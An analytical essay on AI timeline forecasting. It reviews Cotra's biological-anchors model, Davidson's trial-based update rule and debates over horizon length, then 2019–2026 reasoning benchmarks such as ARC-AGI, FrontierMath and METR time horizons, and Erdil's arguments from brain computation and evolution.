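A forecaster can accept the method without accepting these dates. One admiring reader argued, in a review posted with the *Draft report on AI timelines*, that everyone should derive their timelines from some version of the model. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computation can raise the requirement, then lower it at whatever rate they expect data collection to improve. This flexibility helps forecasters find where they disagree, but the method cannot settle how hard the task is, because the forecaster has to supply that assumption.

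### Kokotajlo and Shah on what "hard" means

In January 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Kokotajlo, who expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did, argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do nearly as well. Before aeroplanes existed, people did not know how some birds stay up for so long without flapping their wings, but this was a poor reason to think powered flight was far away. He thought this argument weakly supported the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra had assigned a weight of only 5%.

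Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI safety research, agreed with most of this in the comments, but his timelines were still close to Cotra's. The two men tried to find out why.

They soon reached the question of general reasoning. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text from the internet, but it could do many tasks for which nobody had trained it. Kokotajlo thought there was about a 25% chance that if later models became highly skilled at the whole range of language tests, it would be because they had developed general intelligence. Shah put this at 10 or 20%, and later settled on 15% for the sake of argument. He thought Kokotajlo's figure depended on the idea that intelligence has a simple core that a system either has or lacks, which he mostly rejected. (Kokotajlo said he hoped that his argument didn't depend on this, because he rejected it too.)

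The answer affects the horizon length. Suppose we want a system that can manage a research project lasting several months. If predicting text can teach a model to reason about unfamiliar problems, it might be able to manage a project without having practised on one, and training then needs only short horizons. If the model has to learn from the outcomes of whole projects, each sample covers months of experience, and training takes millions of times more computation.

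| | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Shah | 30% | 40% | 10% |

Shah suggested that his disagreement with Kokotajlo about general reasoning explained half of the difference between their figures. This fits their figures, which differed by 20 percentage points on short horizons and by 10 on whether broad skill would reflect general intelligence.

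The difference in weights has only a modest effect on the date. If we average the typical requirements from Cotra's model on a logarithmic scale, using each man's weights for the three horizons, Shah's average is about four times Kokotajlo's. Fivefold growth a year would cover that difference in less than a year. The weights matter more for the chance of early success, since Kokotajlo thought it was 50% likely that a short horizon would be enough and Shah only 30%. But much of the gap between their timelines must have other causes.

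They also disagreed about what it means to call a task hard. Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-3 had scored about 50% on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to graduate level, while every other AI system had scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing. He thought most literate English speakers would do worse than GPT-3. Shah expected that a search engine could beat GPT-3 on those questions, and he didn't know what Kokotajlo meant by calling them hard. People do badly on them, but people also do badly at arithmetic, which is easy for a calculator.

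Kokotajlo replied that by "hard" he meant difficult to get AI systems to do well. He imagined all tasks ranked by this difficulty. Somewhere in the ranking is the easiest task that would transform the world if machines could do it, so as machines succeed at harder tasks, they must be getting closer to that one.

This definition ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines rather than people, so it avoids the mistake people made about chess. It also means that nobody can tell where an unsolved task is on the line until a machine succeeds at it. GPT-3's successes showed that it had moved some distance along the line, but Kokotajlo still needed a reason to think that the transformative task was nearby. His best reason was that nobody had trained GPT-3 for the tests it passed, which made it better evidence than AlexNet or AlphaGo that general reasoning might come from short-horizon training.

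By the end they thought they disagreed less than they had at first, and Kokotajlo said that what remained came down to different intuitions.

### Davidson's update rule

Davidson's 2021 model treats research as a series of trials, each of which might produce AGI. The forecaster has to choose a first-trial probability, but does not need a horizon length or an estimate of the brain's computing power.

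Davidson rejected Laplace's rule of succession because it implies that the very first year of AI research had a 50% chance of producing AGI. This inflates later estimates too, and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, f. With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is:

1 ÷ (1/f + n)

We can think of this as adding imaginary evidence. A forecaster who chooses f = 1/300 reasons as if they had already seen one success in 300 trials. Seventy real failures make it one success in 370. The chance of success at some point in the next m trials is:

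m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

If each year since 1956 is a trial and there have been 70 failures, then with f = 1/300 the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. With f = 1/50, it is 10 ÷ 129, or 7.8%.

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
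| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |

Failure lowers an optimist's estimate much more than a pessimist's. An optimist who starts with a 1/2 chance of success in the first year has an estimate 150 times as high as a pessimist who starts at 1/300. After seventy failures, the optimist's estimate is only about five times as high. The pessimist's has fallen only from 0.33% to 0.27% a year, because they expected those failures.

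Davidson used his reference classes to choose f, the first-trial probability. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thought anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. With his settings, an f of 1/X means roughly even odds of success within X years. Using chess, which took 47 years, as the precedent suggests an f of about 1/47, slightly above the highest value Davidson considered defensible. Someone who holds the ordinary-difficulty view could still use 1/47 for general reasoning alone and a lower figure for AGI as a whole.

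He also tried other definitions of a trial. Progress may depend less on the passing of time than on the number of researchers and the amount of computation they use. He therefore ran versions in which a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so they packed many more trials into the years before 2036. These are the resulting chances of AGI by then:

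| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the 2036 figure ranged from 1% to 18%. He also tried requiring several separate achievements before AGI could arrive. This lowered the chance of success in the early decades of research but barely changed the 2036 figure, because he did not specify in the model how many of the achievements researchers had already made.

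For anyone who thinks general reasoning is harder than chess, the forecast depends heavily on the unit used to measure difficulty. If "ten times harder" means ten times as many years, 47 years becomes 470. If it means ten times as much computation, and computation grows fivefold a year, the extra time is less than a year and a half. People who agree about how hard reasoning is can therefore produce very different timelines. Computation seems the better unit for image recognition, where progress had depended mainly on more data and faster computers. If general reasoning depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, extra computation may help very little, and years of research are the more sensible unit.

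### How the biological-anchors model has held up

By 2026, forecasters could compare Cotra's assumptions with several years of data. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that she was right about most things but that her median was about twenty years too late, judged against other forecasts because AGI had not arrived. She had correctly expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and her estimates of spending and the price of computation were both close.

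Cotra's largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The research organisation Epoch AI found that they improved by about 200% a year, or a factor of three. Computation itself grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective computation, which counts both, grew by a factor of about 10.7. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6, which happens to match the actual growth in computation alone.

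Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She used a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a well-defined test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative system. Later research found faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

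In 2021, Kokotajlo asked whether Shah would bet, at ten to one, that nobody would match GPT-3 with a hundredth of the computation by 2030. Shah refused, partly because he expected algorithms for systems like GPT-3 to improve faster than the rate in Cotra's model. A hundredfold improvement takes just over four years if algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, and nearly eighteen if they improve by 30% a year.

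The table shows how much this one error matters. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and gives the date when effective computation, growing at a constant rate, would reach the typical requirement under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
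| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow. The right-hand column is close to the result of a more careful calculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 model by Davidson that built on Cotra's. That moved the model's AGI forecast to 2030.

Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the extreme estimates cancel out and the gap between them is small compared with the twelve or so orders of magnitude that AI had to cover. This is fair for a mid-century forecast, but for a forecast of around 2030, the five years between the short and long horizons are most of the time remaining.

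His claim that METR's results rule out the short horizon is less convincing. He argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, yet AGI hasn't arrived. This treats horizon length as the length of task a model can complete, but Cotra defined it by how often a model gets feedback in training. On her definition, the short-horizon hypothesis predicts transformative AI at around 10^32 FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth, effective computation had reached only about 10^29 by 2026, so nobody has tested the hypothesis yet. If anything, models that learned largely by predicting the next word can do tasks lasting hours, which is evidence for Kokotajlo's side of the argument. The lifetime hypothesis has done worse. Effective computation passed its typical requirement in about 2025, but the economy is not doubling every two and a half years.

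Some critics think the method has problems beyond one wrong number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had objected to the whole method, partly because he expected new approaches to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change has occurred. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that one has, at least in part. From about 2024, developers improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, and the essay attributes much of the recent progress to this. A commenter objected that the benefit is limited, because long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

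The essay also questions the averaging. If someone estimates a quantity by multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. This method fails if one guess has no connection to the truth. The essay says the evolution anchor is such a guess, because nearly all of its computation takes place in nematodes, which have little bearing on how humans evolved. It argues that we should also doubt the other estimates, because the same process produced them.

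In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander highlighted a more specific objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which have little to do with machine learning. Schneider-Joseph noted that the same comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The requirement was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra then reduced it for each later year of progress. If her estimate would have been the same in 2000, it is unclear which year the reductions should start from. At Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, moving the starting point by five years changes the requirement by a factor of about 240.

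## 2019 to 2026: tests of whether language models can reason generally

Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed in 2021 about whether a model trained only to predict text could come to reason about unfamiliar problems. Researchers have since tested much stronger language models on puzzles, planning, mathematics and research. A high score may mean a model reasons generally, but it may also come from heavy training on similar tasks or from a good harness. The harness is the software that presents the task to the model, carries out its actions, and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

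### Chollet's definition and an ARC puzzle

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills also takes account of how far a test departs from the practice that came before it. He called this generalisation difficulty and measured it as a fraction:

generalisation difficulty = H(S given T) ÷ H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If H(S) is 1,000 bits and H(S given T) is 200 bits, the difficulty is 0.2. If T already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the test doesn't measure adaptation to new problems. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so the formula can guide test designers but can't be used to calculate a score.

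Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new input. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge he thought people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals and that shapes have an inside and an outside. He ruled out words, arrows and concepts such as "cat", because a solver could have learned them elsewhere.

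*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains one grey cell. The grids below are invented examples that follow its rule. A filled square is a grey cell, and each output row is a single colour.

| Row | Example 1 | Output | Example 2 | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ■ · · | red | · ■ · | yellow | · · ■ |
| Middle | · · ■ | green | ■ · · | red | · · ■ |
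| Bottom | · ■ · | yellow | · ■ · | yellow | ■ · · |

The first example fits at least two rules, since the colour might depend on the row's height or on where the grey cell is. In the second example the top row is yellow instead of red, which rules out height. A row is red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. In the test grid the grey cell is on the right in the top and middle rows and on the left in the bottom row, so the answer is green, green, red.

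Other rules still fit the original examples. Beger and colleagues mention a program that extends this puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, although a solver would have little reason to think of it. The designer of every ARC puzzle therefore assumes that the solver will find the same rule natural. People usually do, but a machine that failed might be reasoning well from different assumptions.

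### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A person takes about 30 seconds to solve the average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs competitions and checks the scores of leading models. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, as early chess programs searched through moves. For several years, larger language models did not do much better. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on each puzzle's examples before answering.

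OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that language models could improve quickly if they worked through a problem at length before answering. The foundation verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle, and later reported a verified score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in a July 2026 post.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds on average. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, using a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both tests as effectively saturated, with little room left for the best scores to rise, and credited much of the improvement to harnesses.

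Training on similar puzzles probably helped too. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, by design or by accident. Developers can also have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. A hidden puzzle may then be new to the model but very close to ones it has practised.

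To find gaps that the usual score would miss, Beger and colleagues gave five models the same examples but asked them to use the rule in other ways, such as writing it as a program, judging whether new pairs of grids obey it, repairing a pair that breaks it, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. The three proprietary models produced the right grid for 84–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Individual models passed all five new tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and for 50 newly written puzzles the share was 1–8%.

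Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than independence would predict, because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in every form. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. They did not formally study how people do on the five tests, and many people who can solve a grid puzzle could not write a program for it.

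Models can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. In some cases, a model wrote a correct program for the rule but answered another question about it wrongly. The wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time, but this low figure is unsurprising because a correct program will disagree with nearly any wrong answer. These errors are a reason to doubt that a correct grid always reflects a firm grasp of the rule.

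### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, then use what they have learned on later, harder levels. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

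The score depends on how many actions the player needs on first meeting a game:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level, and credit for beating it is capped. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people, and then gets stuck, scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for the game.

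The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%. The foundation designs every version of the test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its earlier report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A low first score partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks, so it doesn't measure what share of all reasoning tasks machines still fail.

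The foundation also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level, so a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The two figures are compatible because the human standard for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it.

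By late July, Claude Opus 5 had the best verified score, 30.16%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which OpenAI suspected was partly due to the harness.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the 25 public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material when space ran short. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

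When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it in both set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning and summarises long histories. The table gives the score and the approximate cost of the whole run on the semi-private games, which developers cannot see in advance. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

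| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. On the same harness, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, while correcting TNW's own coverage, that those two scores came from different harnesses.

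For the question of general reasoning, the 99.9% deserves more weight than TNW's headline suggests. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about how to play. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as every human tester could. The foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, and it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes. This is a reasonable demand to make of an AGI, but it is largely a demand about managing memory. (Hendrycks and colleagues had also found a large gap between reasoning and memory in GPT-5.)

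Other harnesses supply much more of the solution. Researchers built one around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers supplied the strategy, so it worked only where their ideas applied. ARC Prize gave its first competition prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an entry that used a small model in a similar harness, which turns each game into a programming problem and lets the model write and run code. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in Strands Agents' harness. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such claims, and it has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that an unchecked score on those games can mean little.

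Astra's training might also have included similar games. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so memorising the public set would not be enough. But a developer could generate thousands of lookalike games for training, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this. The same method probably helped models with the earlier grid puzzles, and the score cannot rule it out here.

Astra's play does look like learning. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. This is close to the test Brian proposed in 2018, which was for a program to learn video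 games in about as many attempts as a person needs. It also goes beyond what AlphaZero did, because nobody gave Astra the rules.

People are still much cheaper. Astra's best Provider Adapter run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. The foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC-AGI-1 remained a serious obstacle for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. The ordinary-difficulty view treats adapting to an unfamiliar game as one more ability, so the shorter time is not very surprising on that view. Someone who holds the hardest-last view can reply that the games are still tidy. ARC Prize notes that they behave predictably, have fixed goals and come in a single format, and it says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI.

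### Planning with blocks

Before reasoning models appeared, some of the best evidence that language models couldn't reason generally came from Blocksworld, a family of planning problems about stacking coloured blocks. A player may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

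The shortest plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. To find it, the player has to consider how the steps will affect each other, rather than handle the two parts of the goal one at a time. If the player moves C to the table and then puts A on B, B can't go onto C until the player removes A. If the player starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom.

Language models did badly on such problems, although larger ones did better. Since their training text contains many descriptions of stacking blocks, the larger models might have just remembered more examples. Researchers therefore made obfuscated versions, which keep the structure of each problem but replace the familiar words. In one version an object can "feast" another object, and in another the words become random strings of letters and digits. A conventional planning program would find these no harder, because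 it uses only the structure. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, even the biggest language models solved almost none of the obfuscated problems.

The essay's author considered this the strongest evidence that larger models would not overcome the problem. In mid-2024 he gave only a 10% chance that language models on their own would reach the 85% needed for ARC's grand prize before systems that combined them with other tools. But he also saw a flaw in the obfuscated test. Its sentences are unnatural English, and a person could hardly follow the version with random strings, so models may have failed some problems because they didn't understand the question.

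Later that year another paper reported much better results for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on both the ordinary and the obfuscated problems. The author added a note to his essay saying that this should make readers significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason generally. Remembering text about blocks does not explain success on the obfuscated problems well, because they never mention blocks. The result is weaker support for the belief that size alone would be enough, because o1-preview also reasoned for longer before answering than earlier models did.

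Two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had argued that models might fail on long plans simply because they are unreliable at individual steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step plan only 46% of the time (0.95^15). To complete 90% of such plans, it needs to get 99.3% of steps right. An improvement of about four percentage points per step can therefore look like a new ability.

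Some of the tests were also faulty. A reader of the essay examined a set of travel-planning problems and found a 14-day trip that called for five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. Those stays total 16 days, so they fit only if a day split between two cities counts towards both. The author then warned readers to be sceptical of the paper that used these problems.

### Reasoning without specialist knowledge

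*ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models do well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where developers can check answers exactly, whereas people's reasoning is not bound by what they know about a field. That is too generous to people, since few of us can reason well about contract law or organic chemistry without studying them. But the argument is still a reason to test models on problems that are hard but need little knowledge.

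*General365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 such problems and three variations on each. None requires more than school-level knowledge. In one, five people, A to E, stand in line from youngest to oldest. One is 35, and the ages of the other four, two of whom are 12, add up to 51. D is five years older than B, E is older than A, C stands next to D, and A stands next to B. A is from Morocco, and the second person in line is from South Africa. The task is to find the product of all the ages C could be.

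The two unknown ages add up to 27. Since two people's ages differ by five, the unknown ages are 10 and 17, 11 and 16, or 7 and 20. In the last two cases B is the youngest, which puts A second, but the second person is not from Morocco. The ages are therefore 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35, with D fourth. Only two orders fit the remaining facts, A-B-C-D-E and A-B-E-D-C, so C is 12 or 35 and the answer is 420. The full problem has seven more facts about clothes and shoes, none of which affects the answer.

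Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and the best, Gemini-3-Pro, got 62.8% of the problems right. Models had particular trouble with problems that contained misleading information or rules that defy common sense, and with finding the best of several workable strategies. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject, because leading models get nearly perfect scores in mathematics and physics competitions.

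The results don't fully support this conclusion. Liu and colleagues discarded problems that top models could easily solve, so scores were bound to be lower than on an unfiltered test. The score would also be easier to interpret alongside a human score, because many people would give up on the puzzle about the five strangers. The results also don't fit neatly with the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* about exact checking, because these problems too have definite answers that developers could use in training.

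The test makes shortcuts harder. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro compare problems with their closest neighbours and rate how similar the reasoning was from 0 to 5. The average was 2.16, while two older collections of reasoning problems scored above 4.7, so practice on one problem should help less with the next. They have also kept half the questions private. Gemini-3-Pro still led their table in May 2026, but developers have since released much stronger models, including Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of a general ranking. The 62.8% is best read as a result for models from around the start of 2026.

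### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 98%. The two figures come from slightly different sets, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

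A model can't solve Tier 4 problems by recalling textbook exercises, but it may still depend on heavy training on other mathematics, where developers can generate problems and check answers automatically. Like Go, mathematics offers almost unlimited practice with a clear result. But practice at Go prepared AlphaGo for more positions in the same game, while a research problem may require a combination of ideas that no practice problem contained.

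Open problems are a stronger test because nobody knows the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in a release titled "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Logical errors are very unlikely in a Lean proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those proofs themselves.

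If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct, models trained on known mathematics have solved problems that were not in their training text. Within mathematics, that would meet the first meaning of general reasoning, which is solving novel problems. It would be weaker evidence about other subjects, particularly those where nobody can check an answer quickly. In 2021, Soares had also placed certain kinds of theorem proving very close to AGI.

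### Longer and open-ended work

METR estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people different lengths of time, then fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, "Time Horizon 1.1", this horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

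The 80% horizon is much shorter. If a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes a person twice as long, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has two-to-one odds at four hours and four-to-one odds, or 80%, at two hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that it was also growing quickly, doubling about every 4.2 months.

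Long time horizons show that models can stay on track through many steps of reasoning, which the calculation about 15-step plans would once have made seem unlikely. They are weaker evidence of how widely the models can reason. Developers have trained models heavily on programming, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which people don't have when they must first decide what the problem is.

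In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

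Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to satisfy. But the agents managed all of the engineering, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result. In research, nobody provides a score along the way, and the agents had to decide which experiments would convince an expert. Developers also have the least to train on for this kind of work, because the verdict on a research project takes months to arrive and experts often disagree about it.

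## 2024 to 2026: estimating difficulty from the brain and from evolution

When every model scores close to zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend, and the scores hardly help them decide whether success is two years away or fifty. In two essays, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed that forecasters estimate the difficulty of such tasks from the human brain, which can already do them. He expects abstract reasoning to be easier for machines than seeing and moving, which fits neither the ordinary-difficulty view nor the hardest-last view.

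### What the brain computes and what the genome can store

In December 2024, Erdil described the brain as a neural network with about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. This gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, about as much as one H100, a processor widely used in AI. Over the first thirty years of life, that comes to 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's lifetime anchor started from 10^24 FLOP, the centre of this range.

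If each synapse is like one weight in a neural network and takes one byte to store, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has around 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits, which means the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400). Even 750 megabytes could store fewer than one in 100,000 of the brain's weights, and humans share a good deal of their DNA with plants, which have no brain.

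Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have set the brain's weights the way training sets a network's. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, the rules by which synapses change with experience, and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. Evolution's role was closer to designing a network and its training procedure, with each design taking a lifetime to test.

AI developers already use as much computation as the brain does, and far more data. Erdil reasons that AI would already be superhuman if its algorithms were as good as the brain's, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. The brain's algorithms aren't better for everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

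The comparison depends on an accurate count of the brain's operations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that neurons might do more computation than people think. If so, some of the advantage that Erdil attributes to better algorithms may come from extra computation.

### Why old skills should be hard to match

Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best for old skills that strongly affected how many descendants an animal left. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even when laboratory bacteria need resistance to an antibiotic, the resistant ones can take hundreds of generations to predominate. Seeing and moving are old and valuable. Moravec's explanation relied on age alone. Erdil considers this inadequate because communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that an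 animal gains little from communicating well if the animals around it communicate badly, so selection for this skill was weak until humans developed culture.

The reasoning that sets humans apart from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have optimised it heavily. Developers should therefore be able to match it with algorithms much worse than the brain's best, particularly where they have more data than a person could see in a lifetime.

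This argument assumes that more time produces a better design. If evolution reached a nearly ideal visual system early, the hundreds of millions of years since would have added little. Erdil acknowledges this, and takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as a sign that long optimisation does help. But this reasoning is partly circular, because AI's poor performance is also what the theory is supposed to explain.

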